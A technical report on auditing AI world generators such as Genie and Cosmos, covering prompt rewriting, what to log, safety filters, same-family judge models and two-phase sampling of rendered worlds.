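In a separate test, Duan and colleagues used text to add a second subject to a world that was already running. Human evaluators found the original subject in 92 per cent of cases but the added one in 70 per cent, because the generator sometimes failed to produce it. Both subjects were present, recognisable and doing what the text asked in 26 per cent. Generators therefore sometimes omit what text asks for during an episode, as they do in short clips, whether a user types the text or a model such as Gemini inserts it.

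### How much a later frame can depend on the prompt

Some world generators receive the prompt only indirectly. A developer might have an image generator draw the clinic from the text and then give the world generator only the picture, as Genie 2 required. In that case, probability theory limits how much an auditor can learn from the prompt about the rest of the episode.

Let $T$ be the prompt. Let $X_1$ be the *state* after the first frame, everything the generator will use to continue, and let $X_2$ be the state one step later. If the prompt influences the world only through the first frame, and affects the agent's actions only through what the agent sees, then once $X_1$ is known, the prompt provides no further information about $X_2$.

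The mutual information between the prompt and both states together can be split in two ways:

$$I(T;X_1) + I(T;X_2 \mid X_1) = I(T;X_2) + I(T;X_1 \mid X_2)$$

The term $I(T;X_2 \mid X_1)$ is zero under the two conditions, and $I(T;X_1 \mid X_2)$ can't be negative, so

$$I(T;X_2) \le I(T;X_1)$$

The same step applies to $X_3$, $X_4$ and every later state, so under these conditions a later state can't carry more information about the prompt than an earlier one does. This is the data-processing inequality, and Polyanskiy and Wu study stronger forms of it.

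Suppose half of a developer's prompts put a sleeping dog in a clinic's back room and the other half leave that room empty. The first frame shows only the front room, with the door to the back closed. If the generator's first frames look the same on average for both halves, dogs will turn up in the back room equally often for both. That rate could be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and an audit can't predict it by counting the prompts that include a dog.

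A clue in the first frame loosens the limit slightly. If a dog bowl is visible in 30 per cent of first frames when the prompt mentions a dog and in 10 per cent when it doesn't, and the frames don't differ in any other way, the total variation distance between the two sets of frames is 0.20. The rates of dogs in the back room can therefore differ by at most 20 percentage points.

The inequality sets only an upper limit, so the prompt's influence need not fade, and a clinic can remain a clinic for an hour. The limit applies to the whole state, not the current view. What a frame reveals about the prompt can therefore go from nothing to a lot when the camera turns from a blank wall back to the cages.

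The limit does not apply if the generator receives the text again at each step, as Genie 3 does. In LingBot-World-Infinity, each frame can depend on a prompt describing the background and on the prompts for the current and earlier stretches of video. When the robot opens the door in such a world, the generator still has the words "sleeping dog" and may produce the dog then.

A generator can have the text available and still not follow it, as the failures in *LiveWorld* show. Xu and colleagues noticed another case in Genie 3's first-person worlds, where the camera passed through walls less often when an object, such as a cup, was visible in the character's hand. Without a visible object, describing the character as human in the text didn't fully make up the difference. They give no figures, but the observation suggests that what is already in the frame can matter more than what the text says.

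Actions can also break the limit. If the developer turns each prompt into a goal, such as "bring the tray to the dog in the back room", the agent's route depends on the prompt in ways the first frame doesn't explain. A robot with that goal will open the back door more often than one told to sweep the front room.

### Objects that appear later

Suppose, as an invented example, that an object nobody asked for has a 2 per cent chance of appearing in every ten seconds of an episode. No first frame contains it. If the chances are independent, the share of worlds in which it appears within two minutes is

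$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{12} \approx 0.215$$

That is 21.5 per cent, or about 2,150 of the 10,000 worlds. After one minute it is 11.4 per cent. An auditor who checked the prompts and all 10,000 first frames would not find the object.

Checking a random moment of each episode helps, but the result depends on how long the object stays. If it disappears after ten seconds, it is present at 2 per cent of moments across the two-minute episodes, compared with about 12 per cent if it stays until the end. Neither figure is the share of agents that will encounter the object, so a developer has to decide whether to measure presence at a given moment or at any point in the episode.

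If a developer can tolerate the object in at most 5 per cent of two-minute episodes, the chance of it appearing in any ten seconds has to stay below about 0.43 per cent. A rate that seems negligible for a short clip may therefore be too high for an episode. The rate may also change during an episode. If it doubled from 2 to 4 per cent in the second minute, the two-minute total would rise to 31 per cent, and tests that stopped after one minute would miss the increase.

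Requested objects can disappear in the same way. If each of the clinic's three cages independently has a 2 per cent chance of vanishing in every ten seconds, all three will remain after two minutes in only 48 per cent of worlds. An auditor who checked the cages only in the first frame would miss the loss of at least one cage in more than half of episodes.

### How the route changes the world

Because the generator produces only the places an agent visits, two robots can start from the same prompt, random seed and first frame and end up with different worlds. If one finds a storeroom with a sleeping guard and the other stays by the cages, an inspector who watches only the second robot will report, correctly for that episode, that the world has no people.

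The agent's route can cause each kind of change. Exploring new rooms gives the generator more chances to add something that contradicts the prompt. Returning to a place exposes identity loss, especially if the agent was away long enough for the old frames to leave the context window. An agent that stands still in front of the cages avoids both, so its episode will look more consistent than the generator is.

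Inspectors can't fully control for this by replaying the same keystrokes. Xu and colleagues found that generators move the camera by very different distances and angles in response to the same key. Holding "forward" for ten seconds might take the camera across the clinic in one generator and only as far as the counter in another. By their automatic estimate, Genie 3's first-person movement matched the command exactly in 62 per cent of frames, though part of the mismatch may come from the estimate or from controlling the model through a web browser. To compare two generators fairly, an auditor would have to record the camera's path as well as the keystrokes.

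Walls don't reliably keep the route inside a room either. Xu and colleagues scored models on whether first-person movement respects obstacles, slopes and drops. Genie 3 scored 61.5 out of 100 and Happy Oyster 45.5, while every open model scored below 8. If a prompt describes only a closed room and the robot passes through a wall, the generator has to produce an area the prompt doesn't describe.

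## Prompt rewriting in deployed world generators

In the experiments on images and clips, researchers mostly assume that the generator receives the text they wrote. In deployed world generators, another model often rewrites the prompt first, so the generator receives different text from what an auditor reads. Developers' papers and product pages show where this happens.

### Why developers put a rewriter in front of the generator

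A generator learns from captioned clips how text relates to video, so it works best with text that resembles those captions. NVIDIA cut roughly 100 million clips from about 20 million hours of video for the first version of Cosmos, a family of world models for robots and self-driving cars. According to NVIDIA's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), a vision-language model then wrote a caption for every 256 frames, or about eleven seconds at 24 frames per second.

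A captioning model can describe the floor, the lighting and the camera movement in every training clip, but users usually type much less. If the captions are long and detailed, a prompt like "a robot in a kitchen" resembles almost nothing in the training data, and the results may suffer. The usual remedy is a prompt rewriter, which expands the user's text into something closer to a training caption. NVIDIA's rewriter for Cosmos is based on a large language model.

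Captions written by models may also change where defaults come from. Rassin and colleagues traced many defaults in image generators to human captions that leave out the obvious, such as the colour of a banana. A captioning model told to describe everything would include the colour. When a user then types only "a banana", the rewriter may specify the colour before the prompt reaches the generator.

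A developer can train a rewriter by having a model shorten long captions to something a user might type, then training the rewriter to recover the long captions from the short ones. Each pair always agrees because the short caption comes from the long one, but many other long captions would fit the same short text. The rewriter therefore learns to add whatever detail usually accompanies such scenes in the training data.

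One of Google DeepMind's sample prompts for Genie 4 shows how much detail is involved. It takes 52 words to describe a watermelon on a plinth in a courtyard. Compared with those last eight words, the full prompt adds 15 details:

| Short version | Details in the full prompt | Number added |
|---|---|---|
| A watermelon | Whole, glossy, green-striped, in the centre of the plinth | 4 |
| A plinth | Stone, weathered | 2 |
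| A courtyard | Green garden foliage, clear blue sky, soft-focus background | 3 |
| Lighting left open | Bright, warm, afternoon sun | 3 |
| Nothing about the air | Droplets, lit from behind, in slow motion | 3 |

Google DeepMind doesn't say whether a person or a model wrote the full prompt, but a rewriter given the short version would have to make similar choices. Green is a safe guess for the color because most watermelons are green, but nothing in the short version makes droplets a safe guess. Someone who typed the short version and got droplets would call them unprompted detail, even though the generator had only followed the rewritten prompt.

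### From a trained rewriter to a written template

NVIDIA's current version, *Cosmos 3* (2026), handles text, images, video, sound and robot actions in one model. Its appendices include written instructions (templates) for a language model that rewrites prompts, with separate templates for generating images from text and for generating video from a starting image. An auditor can read the templates to learn what the rewriter is supposed to do, but needs the rewritten prompts to see what it actually did.

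The appendices also contain a schema, or fixed list of fields, for image captions. A rewriter that has to fill in every field must supply details the user left out. For example, a field for each person's clothing would force it to choose clothes for everyone in the scene. A schema also makes the audit easier, because a program can count the values in each field without interpreting prose.

Developers can instruct a rewriter to preserve what the user wrote, but this works better for things the user requested than for things the user excluded or didn't mention. In the veterinary clinic, a rewriter could keep all three cages and still add a cat on the counter, since the addition removes nothing the user wrote. A rewriter that imitates captions may also drop "no people", because captions mostly describe what is visible. The tests on video models don't settle whether dropping the phrase does any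 harm.

Some conditioning text comes from neither the user nor the rewriter. The Cosmos 3 appendix includes a negative prompt about three pages long for its generator. A developer who uses this negative prompt applies it to every world, but it does not appear in any of the ten thousand written prompts.

NVIDIA has released the code and the models, so a developer can run the rewriting step separately on all ten thousand prompts, then examine and correct the results before paying to render anything. If the developer saves the corrected texts and sends exactly those to the generator, no further rewriting can invalidate the audit.

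### How much more the conditioning text reveals

Prompt rewriting spells out in text some details that the generator would otherwise fill in, so an auditor can see them. How much this helps depends on how many of the unrequested details the rewriter adds.

Let $R(c \mid p)$ be the probability that the rewriter turns the written prompt $p$ into the conditioning text $c$, and let $g(c)$ be the share of renders of $c$ that contain a person. If the written prompt affects the world only through the conditioning text, then

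$$q(p) = \sum_c R(c \mid p)\, g(c)$$

In the earlier invented example, 500 of 10,000 prompts asked for a person, and people also appeared in 8 per cent of the other 9,500 worlds. Suppose the rewriter adds a person to 6 per cent of those 9,500 prompts. The generator shows a person in 90 per cent of renders when the conditioning text includes one, and in 2.8 per cent when it doesn't. The unprompted rate is still

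$$0.06 \times 0.90 + 0.94 \times 0.028 \approx 0.08$$

An auditor who reads the written prompts finds 500 requests for people. One who reads the conditioning text finds 1,070, if the rewriter keeps all of the original requests. About 1,210 worlds actually contain people, so logging the conditioning text closes most of the gap. If the rewriter had added no people and the generator had produced the whole 8 per cent, both auditors would have found 500.

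If the written prompt influences the world only through the conditioning text, then by the data-processing inequality the conditioning text is on average at least as informative about the world as the written prompt. This may not hold if the developer also uses the written prompt to draw a starting picture or to set the agent's goal, so an auditor should keep both texts.

Rewriters can have their own defaults. If one adds afternoon sun whenever a prompt doesn't specify the light, ten thousand varied prompts could lead to mostly sunny worlds. Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page has five sample prompts that describe the environment and the character separately. Four specify sunlight, and the fifth, a twelve-word prompt about the Royal Opera House, doesn't specify the lighting. Five prompts chosen for a showcase aren't reliable evidence about any rewriter, but a developer can run the same count on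 a log of ten thousand conditioning texts in seconds.

This is a reason to distrust an audit of the written prompts, but not an audit of the log, which would show the excess of sunshine. However, the log has to cover every render, because a language model can expand the same prompt differently each time. One expansion of the clinic prompt may include a cat and the next may not. If an auditor checks one expansion per prompt and the system then rewrites the prompts again, the generator receives different text from what the auditor checked.

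### The picture between the prompt and the world

Project Genie also turns the user's text into an image before generating a world. The January 2026 version combined Genie 3 with Gemini and the image generator Nano Banana Pro. Users could preview their world as an image and modify it before entering (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026).

Genie 4 users also get a preview. According to Google DeepMind's *How to create effective prompts with Genie*, the preview for a text-only prompt influences how the world looks, and users should check it before they enter. The guide also recommends the Gemini app for rewriting and expanding descriptions. A model may therefore have written the prompt that a user submits, so an auditor would also need the earlier draft to know what the user originally asked for.

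The same guide advises users to keep descriptions to the point and write short declarative sentences. This seems inconsistent with its advice to expand descriptions and with Google DeepMind's long sample prompts. The best length for a Genie prompt is evidently not settled.

The preview works as a small output audit, but it also makes the results depend on whether somebody checks it. Suppose 8 per cent of previews for the clinic contain an unrequested person, and each world begins as its preview shows. A user who discards those previews and tries again will always start with an empty clinic, while an automated pipeline that accepts the first preview will start with a person in 8 per cent of its worlds. The prompt is identical in both cases, so a prompt audit can't distinguish them.

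Even an approved preview shows only one view, and Rivas and colleagues warn that generated worlds may not always follow prompts or images closely.

Pictures can also carry content that no text records. In another of Google DeepMind's samples, Genie 4 is prompted to turn an illustrated city street into a world with the same composition and colour palette as a reference image. Someone with only the prompt can't tell what the palette is. Google's API also lets developers start from a reference image alone, in which case there is no opening prompt to audit.

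### What Gemini does during a Genie 4 session

In Genie 4, Gemini adapts the user's typed instructions to the scene. Between inputs, it also "monitors and steers the scene" to keep the world progressing cohesively, according to a Google DeepMind explanation quoted by NDTV. The world can therefore change course without a new instruction from the user.

According to ETV Bharat, Gemini 3.8 Flash handles longer events by monitoring the scene, dividing a task into steps and checking whether each step has happened correctly. It revises the plan if the user intervenes or the simulation changes.

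This could make worlds follow their prompts more closely. In Kang and Zwicker's sandcastle example, the video model produced the castle but never the wave. A supervising model that detected the missing wave could prompt for it again. The presence claim might then hold more often for events in Genie 4 than the tests on short clips suggest.

However, a world can be cohesive and still depart from its prompt. If the clinic has gradually turned into a pet shop and the user types "a customer comes in", adapting the event to the scene would probably produce someone shopping for a pet. That would make sense on screen but take the world further from its description. Steering may therefore reduce visible contradictions without reducing departures from the original prompt.

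A model can steer a world generator with text, as Gemini 4 Argon did when it sent captions to Genie 4 in the robotics experiment. Google DeepMind used the captions to simulate Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, playing draughts. An opening prompt could describe the robot and the board, but an auditor would need the captions to know what the robot was supposed to do next.

Developers can easily log such captions if their own software sends them. It is less clear what a log of an ordinary Genie 4 session would contain, because Google DeepMind specifies text captions only for the robotics experiment. If Gemini also steers in some other way, even a complete text log will miss part of its influence.

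No one can read these additions in advance, because they depend on the current scene, which depends on the agent's route. The additions could also outnumber the opening prompts. If a model sent one caption every ten seconds, it would send about 60,000 captions over 10,000 one-minute episodes.

Gemini also works on the worlds that developers generate through the API. Google says Gemini's reasoning there "keeps the world state consistent and coherent throughout". Before planning an audit, a developer should find out whether the API returns the adapted text and whether they can turn the adaptation off.

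Google's statements show that Gemini can alter an instruction or steer a scene, but not how often it does so or how different the worlds would be without it. To measure the effect, someone would have to render each prompt several times with the extra model and several times without it. Developers can run this test with Cosmos 3 because they can control the text that reaches the generator, but whether they can run it on a hosted service depends on what the provider allows.

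### What an auditor should log

A useful log has to connect each world to everything that shaped it, including the parts that nobody on the developer's team wrote:

| What to record for each render | When it becomes available |
|---|---|
| The written prompt | Before rendering |
| The final conditioning text | Before rendering, if the developer can run the rewriter separately |
| Default text, including any negative prompt | Before rendering, if the provider discloses it |
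| The starting picture and any previews the user rejected | Before the episode |
| Each instruction during the episode, in the user's words and in its adapted form | During the episode |
| Captions and events that a model adds without a request | During the episode |

The entries from the episode need timestamps. Without them, an auditor who sees a receptionist walk into the clinic can't tell whether she came before or after Gemini added a caption about visitors. She may have been requested if the caption came first, but otherwise Gemini may only have described someone the generator had already added.

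The developer should also record the generator and rewriter versions and keep a copy of the rewriting template. A change to the template can alter thousands of conditioning texts while the written prompts stay the same. Without a copy of the template, the auditor may not be able to explain a change in the output, such as all the courtyards becoming sunny.

Auditors also need to record inputs other than text. NVIDIA uses the word "prompt" for several kinds of input to specialised versions of Cosmos, including action commands and trajectories. If a developer gives such a model a starting video of a room and a list of movements for a robot, the movement prompts describe where the robot goes, while the room's contents come from the video.

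## Pipelines in which language models write the prompts, and what their builders check

Even with a complete log of what went into each world, somebody still has to check the result. Four published pipelines give an idea of which checks builders consider worthwhile. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had language models invent tasks for a simulated robot and write the simulator code for them. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) trained an agent in worlds from Genie 3. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) generated driving videos with models built on Cosmos. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3 to simulate traffic for its self-driving cars.

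| | Who or what writes the specification | What renders it | What the builders check, and when | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faldor and colleagues | Language models write a task, then code | PyBullet, a physics simulator | Before training: whether the code runs and the task is interesting. After training: whether the robot succeeds | 1 of 23 tasks as uninteresting, in one run |
| SIMA Team | Not stated | Genie 3 | After each attempt: how well the agent did its task | Not stated |
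| Ren and colleagues | A language model rewrites captions of driving videos | Video models built on Cosmos | After rendering: whether the video has visible faults | 3% |
| Waymo | Engineers | A model built on Genie 3 | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the checks in the table directly asks whether a world matches its description.

### Worlds written as code

OMNI-EPIC predates Genie 3, and its worlds are simple, but its checks are the most thoroughly described. A language model reads some earlier tasks, including ones the robot failed, and describes a new one, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. A language model then turns the description into a Python program. The program has separate functions to place the bridge and the robot, move the segments, reward progress, and end the attempt if the robot falls off.

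If the program produces errors, the model receives the error messages and has up to five attempts to fix the program. If they all fail, the system drops the task. Another model call compares the new task with similar earlier ones and rejects it if it isn't interesting. The robot starts training only after the task passes this check.

In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the system rejected one as uninteresting. That single rejection reveals little about faulty worlds, because the interest check tests for novelty. A longer run of 200 tasks doesn't show how often the code failed, because Faldor and colleagues left out the tasks whose code never ran.

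Code is much easier to audit than a prompt. If the veterinary clinic were a program, an auditor could find the line that creates the cages, see that it creates three, then run the program and check the simulator's log of objects. If nothing in the program creates or loads a person, the clinic will have no people in it, wherever the robot goes and however long it stays. Reading the specification of such a world is nearly enough to establish that something is absent from it.

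A neural generator produces no such log. Its output is pixels, so a person or a judge model has to decide whether they show a cage.

An auditor has to run the program as well as read its code, though, which takes little compute for a simple simulator. The program may load a ready-made 3D model from a file, and a file called "desk" may include a lamp. If two objects start in overlapping positions, the physics engine may throw them apart. The worlds also look much less realistic than Genie's, and if a video model redraws them to look real, it may change the layout, as happened in the *WorldDraft* tests.

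The code may also fail to match the description. The mop bucket by the door might become a grey cylinder, or the program might omit it without an error. The closest OMNI-EPIC comes to testing for this is a function that checks whether the robot has succeeded. But the language model writes that function along with the environment, so a misunderstanding of the task can affect both. For example, if the model implements "cross the bridge" as "get past a certain point", a robot that walks around the bridge counts as successful.

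Faldor and colleagues wanted a vision-language model to judge success, but the models available in 2024 weren't accurate enough in preliminary tests. In a study with 50 participants, human verdicts matched the success functions' verdicts 72.7 per cent of the time. An auditor can therefore know where every object is and still be wrong about whether the robot completed the task.

### Tasks that change as the agent learns

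OMNI-EPIC writes each task in response to the results so far, so there is no finished list of tasks to audit at the start. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks didn't involve pushing objects. After the robot failed an obstacle course, the system wrote one with fewer obstacles.

This makes sense as teaching, but an error in a world can affect the tasks that follow. If a programming mistake had made the box impossible to push, the robot would have failed in the same way. The system might then have avoided pushing tasks even though the robot could have learned them. An auditor who read the later tasks would find few that involved pushing and could not tell why from their text.

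### SIMA 2 in Genie 3 worlds

SIMA 2 is a later version of the agent that Google DeepMind used to try out Genie 3. It is a Gemini model trained to play games with a keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team divided a set of Genie 3 worlds into urban ones for training and natural ones for testing. Most of the tasks involved navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop.

A separate Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts. The agent's scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks.

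The SIMA 2 team writes that it generated the worlds and that Genie 3 accepts either text or starting frames. The team doesn't say who or what wrote the prompts, whether anyone checked the worlds before the agent entered them, or how many worlds it rejected. SIMA 2 shows that an agent can improve by practising in generated worlds, but it doesn't document a language model writing the prompts for them.

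In SIMA 2's general setup, Gemini watches the running game and proposes tasks that look achievable from its current state. These tasks are less likely than tasks written from the prompt to require an object that the prompt described but the generator left out, such as a lollipop on a shelf. It is unclear from the report whether Gemini also set the tasks in the Genie 3 worlds.

The scores do depend on what Genie 3 rendered, but they combine the quality of the world with the skill of the agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lollipop is missing from a quarter of the shops and that the agent finds it 80 per cent of the time when it is there. The agent then succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts. An agent that finds the lollipop 60 per cent of the time in shops that always have one has the same success rate. A developer who sees only that rate can't tell whether to train the agent for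 longer or fix the worlds.

Searching the videos for lollipops doesn't fully separate these cases. If the agent never turned towards a shelf, Genie 3 never generated it, so there is no fact about whether that shelf had a lollipop. The reported improvement is easier to trust than any single success rate, since missing objects would on average lower the scores both before and after training.

The team adjusted Gemini's scoring rubric to match human preferences on a small set of attempts. For some tasks in commercial games, where no program could determine whether the agent had succeeded, five people rated each video.

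### Filtering generated driving videos

The pipeline built by Ren and colleagues at NVIDIA relies less on text. The positions of lanes, signs and vehicles come from labelled recordings or from software that extracts them from ordinary video. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model, then rewrites the caption of the original drive for golden hour, morning, night, rain, snow, sun and fog. Its instructions are to change only the time or environment and keep the scene and the action. The video model renders each rewritten caption as a clip of about four seconds.

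The researchers publish an example in which a night drive through a suburb is rewritten in rainy, snowy and foggy versions. The rainy version adds puddles and a light breeze. In the snowy version, oncoming cars have "taillights twinkling through the flakes", although a forward-facing camera would see their headlights. An auditor who read the rewritten prompts could catch this mistake before anyone rendered them.

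After rendering, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a related model that accepts video, checks the clips for vanishing objects, distorted shapes, glitches and sudden jumps. The pipeline discarded the 3 per cent of clips that the model flagged. But the model's instructions don't include the prompt or tell it to check the weather, so a flawless clip of a sunny street would probably pass even if the prompt specified snow.

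A filter can also change the mix of worlds. In an invented example, the seven conditions are equally common in the prompts, and the filter rejects 15 per cent of foggy clips, because it mistakes cars fading into fog for vanishing objects, but only 1 per cent of the others. The overall rejection rate is 3 per cent, the same as the published figure. Fog makes up 14.3 per cent of the prompts but only 12.5 per cent of the remaining clips, even if the generator followed every prompt. To avoid this error, a developer should count the prompts of the clips they keep and report rejections by condition.

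There is indirect evidence that the requested weather often appears. The researchers trained software to detect lane markings, using 2,000 real clips with or without an equal number of generated ones in each round of training. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed markings and false detections:

| Test clips | Real clips only | With generated clips | With simple image editing |
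|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.532 | 0.566 | 0.546 |
| Rain | 0.458 | 0.506 | 0.483 |
| Fog | 0.524 | 0.572 | 0.551 |
| Night | 0.547 | 0.581 | 0.558 |

The detector improved most in rain and fog, which would be surprising if the rain and fog prompts had mostly produced clear weather. But it might have improved just as much if a fifth of the fog prompts had failed, so its scores can't replace a count of foggy clips.

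### When the generated world is a test

Waymo's engineers can control a simulation with text or driving inputs, or by placing other road users and changing the road layout. They use text to change the weather and time of day or to create whole scenes, including a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. Waymo describes language as the most flexible of these controls. It does not mention a filter on the results or give a rejection rate in its announcement.

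Waymo wants to use these scenes as a safety benchmark, where omissions are more serious than in training. If the generator leaves the elephant out of a training scene, the car loses one practice run. In a test, the car would drive safely down an empty road, and the developer may record that the car can handle elephants.

The Waymo World Model also produces lidar data, the depth measurements a car makes with lasers. An inspector could use these to check whether an elephant in the camera image has a solid body in the lidar data. But agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be with real sensors, because the same model generates both and could leave the elephant out of both.

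Waymo can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation, and it claims that this gives the highest degree of realism and factuality. An inspector can compare such a simulation with the original video, which isn't possible for a scene created from text.

### Filters before and after rendering

Many generators, including Project Genie, have safety filters for prohibited content. A developer who runs such filters both before and after rendering can see what a check of the prompts can miss.

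NVIDIA's Cosmos filters both prompts and rendered videos. A keyword list and a language model block prompts that involve violence, weapons and other prohibited subjects. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's description of a further step, in which the prompt rewriter "sanitizes" whatever passes. After rendering, a classifier examines the frames and rejects the entire video if it flags any as unsafe. Other software pixelates faces.

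The face filter changes the content of the worlds. If a developer asks for a receptionist and runs these filters, the receptionist's face may be blurred even though no prompt mentions blurring. A robot that needs to recognise when someone is looking at it would learn little from that face. An auditor should therefore inspect the worlds after all filters have run, since those are the worlds the agent sees.

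Rejecting a video because of one flagged frame also discards a larger share of safe videos as they get longer. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one safe frame in 10,000. If its errors are independent, it rejects about 1.2 per cent of safe four-second driving clips with 121 frames, but 13 per cent of safe one-minute episodes with 1,440 frames. Neighbouring frames look alike, so errors will tend to cluster and the real increase should be smaller, but a rejection rate measured on short clips still isn't a reliable guide to the rate for long episodes.

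#### Counting what the prompt check missed

When the output filter rejects a render whose prompt was accepted, either the prompt check missed something or the output filter raised a false alarm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a safety report on an image generator, measures each stage's contribution separately. Graders decide which images violate the rules. OpenAI then calculates what share of those images the prompt check catches, what share the output filter catches, and what share gets past both.

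With invented figures for 1,000 images that violate the rules, the results might be:

| | Image check catches it | Image check misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check catches it | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| Prompt check misses it | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Here the prompt check misses 300 images, but in normal operation the developer would see only 200 of them rejected. The other 100 would reach users without a warning. Counting rejections after an accepted prompt therefore underestimates how many images the prompt check misses, unless false alarms make up the difference.

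In normal operation, the developer also can't fill in the row for images that the prompt check catches, because the system never generates them. To fill it in, a tester has to run the generator on the blocked prompts anyway. Similarly, a developer who deletes every prompt that mentions a dog would have to render some of the deleted prompts to find out whether the deletions were necessary.

Results from safety tests don't carry over to an ordinary set of prompts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, a report on a later model, explains that the test used difficult prompts designed to produce violations, so its figures don't represent normal use. Ten thousand descriptions of clinics and storerooms should produce far fewer violations, and possibly different kinds.

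Safety filters also cover very few of the properties that matter for training. A clinic with two cages instead of three doesn't break any content rule, and neither does a storeroom that is always brightly lit. Every world in a set could pass both filters and still not match its prompt.

#### Describing the output in words

According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the company applied safety classifiers to the prompts for its video model Sora 2 and to several forms of the output, including video frames, audio transcripts, and written descriptions of the scene.

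In an output audit, a developer could have a vision-language model write a scene description of this kind for each world, then search the descriptions for people or cages as quickly as they search the prompts. A description made from the render can include a cat that the prompt doesn't mention, but it can also omit the cat, because a general description covers only some of what is in a scene. Asking the model directly is therefore safer for any property that the developer can name in advance, such as whether a world contains a cat.

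### When one model family writes, rewrites and judges

In the driving pipeline, models from the Qwen family both rewrite the prompts and check the videos. The SIMA 2 agent is built on Gemini, which also scores the agent's attempts and, in the general setup, chooses its tasks. In Genie 4, Gemini steers the scenes, and Google DeepMind says that Gemini Omni anchors the simulations in real-world appearance and behaviour. If a developer also uses Gemini to write the prompts and judge the worlds, models from one family will have influenced every stage.

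Related models may make the same mistakes. Suppose a developer asks a language model for varied indoor scenes and it writes about clinics, offices and hotel lobbies, nearly all of them tidy, level and well lit. A related model that checks the prompts for variety may approve them because it shares the first model's bias toward such scenes. If it also writes the questions for the judge model, it may not include one about ramps or broken lights. The omission may then go unnoticed until the delivery robot encounters them in a real building.

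Ambiguous words can cause a similar problem. A model might write "three bats hang on the storeroom wall" for a sports club, and a related model might list the bats as sports equipment. If the generator draws three animals, a judge model asked only whether there are three bats on the wall will answer yes, so every check passes even though the storeroom is wrong.

The invented table of 1,000 images shows how to measure such overlap. The prompt check misses 30 per cent of the violations and the image check misses 15 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would miss 4.5 per cent, or 45 images. In the table they both miss 100, so the two checks tend to fail on the same images. A developer can do this calculation for any property, but only with a set of worlds that people have labelled, because neither check records the violations that both miss.

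Such overlap can also occur between models from different families, because some images are hard for any model to judge and different companies train their models on much of the same public text and pictures. Replacing Gemini with Qwen as the judge might therefore help less than a developer hopes.

There is also a case for letting a model check work from its own family. Faldor and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that evaluating a solution is often easier for models than producing one. A checker may also have information the writer lacked. In the driving pipeline, the judge receives the finished video, which didn't exist when the rewriter produced the prompt, so a Qwen model can detect that a car vanishes halfway through a clip even if another Qwen model wrote the caption. The risk is greater for judgements that depend on taste or background assumptions, such as whether a set of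 scenes is varied enough.

Human labels are the most direct way to find shared errors. Participants in the OMNI-EPIC study provided them for success functions, and the SIMA Team's preference data provided them for Gemini's scoring. Both sets of labels concern whether an agent completed its task, so they don't show how accurately a model can tell whether a world matches its prompt.

### The comparison that is missing

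None of the four pipelines appears to have a published comparison between the distribution of worlds its prompts described and the distribution it rendered. Their builders had other aims. Faldor and colleagues wanted an endless supply of learnable tasks, the SIMA Team wanted a better agent, and Ren and colleagues wanted better detection software. They could all show progress without knowing how many worlds matched the prompts.

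Builders also choose which results to show. Waymo's announcement shows an elephant, a lion and a flooded cul-de-sac, but not how many attempts each took. The same elephant video could come from a generator that produces an elephant on every attempt or on one attempt in ten. Even the 3 per cent from the driving pipeline depends on how strict the judge model was, so it can't be compared directly with a rejection rate from another pipeline.

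Ren and colleagues could add the missing comparison between requested and generated conditions with little extra work. Each of their clips has a requested condition, and a model already checks every clip before the pipeline accepts or discards it. If that model also labeled the weather and time of day without access to the prompt, the researchers could see how often requests for fog produced fog and what weather the other clips showed.

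## Combining a prompt audit with a sample of rendered worlds

A developer can inspect a few hundred rendered worlds, rather than all of them, to estimate how often the generator renders what the prompt requested. This rate can't be learned from the prompts alone, but auditing them makes the estimate more precise.

### Sort every prompt, then render a few

In the invented example of ten thousand indoor scenes, 5 per cent of the prompts ask for a person and 12.1 per cent of the worlds contain one. The developer knows only the 5 per cent. To estimate the other figure, a language model sorts every prompt into one of two classes, depending on whether it asks for a person. The developer then picks prompts at random within each class, renders each of them once, and looks for people in the worlds. The estimated share is

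$$\hat{S} = \sum_k w_k\, \hat{q}_k$$

$w_k$ is the share of all prompts in class $k$, and $\hat{q}_k$ is the share of inspected worlds from that class that contain a person. The estimate uses the earlier formula for the share of worlds that contain a person, with measured rates in place of the unknown ones.

With 400 renders divided in proportion to the classes, 20 come from prompts that ask for a person and 380 from the rest. If people appear in 18 of the 20 and 30 of the 380, an estimated 12 per cent of worlds contain people.

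Statisticians call this *two-phase sampling* or *double sampling*. It involves taking an easy measurement on many units and a harder one on a few. According to *Note on the double sampling method* (Kono, 1950), Jerzy Neyman first gave the theory in 1938. *Double sampling for stratification* (Sedransk and Treder, 1993) describes it as a common choice when grouping units into classes should help but the units can't be assigned to classes before sampling. Prompts meet this condition because they can't be assigned to classes until a model has read them.

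The language model may put some prompts in the wrong class, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because the developer measures the rate in each class including the misplaced prompts. Poor sorting only makes the classes less useful.

Forgetting the weights biases the estimate. If the developer renders 200 prompts from each class, about 180 worlds from one class and 16 from the other will contain people, together 49 per cent of the sample. Weighting the classes brings the estimate back to 12.1 per cent.

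### How many renders the prompts save

A simple random sample of 400 worlds, which ignores the classes, has a 95 per cent margin of error of

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.121 \times 0.879}{400}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 percentage points. With the renders divided in proportion to the classes, the margin is about 2.7 points. The even split of 200 and 200 gives 3.6 points, which is worse than ignoring the classes, because it spends half of the renders on a twentieth of the prompts.

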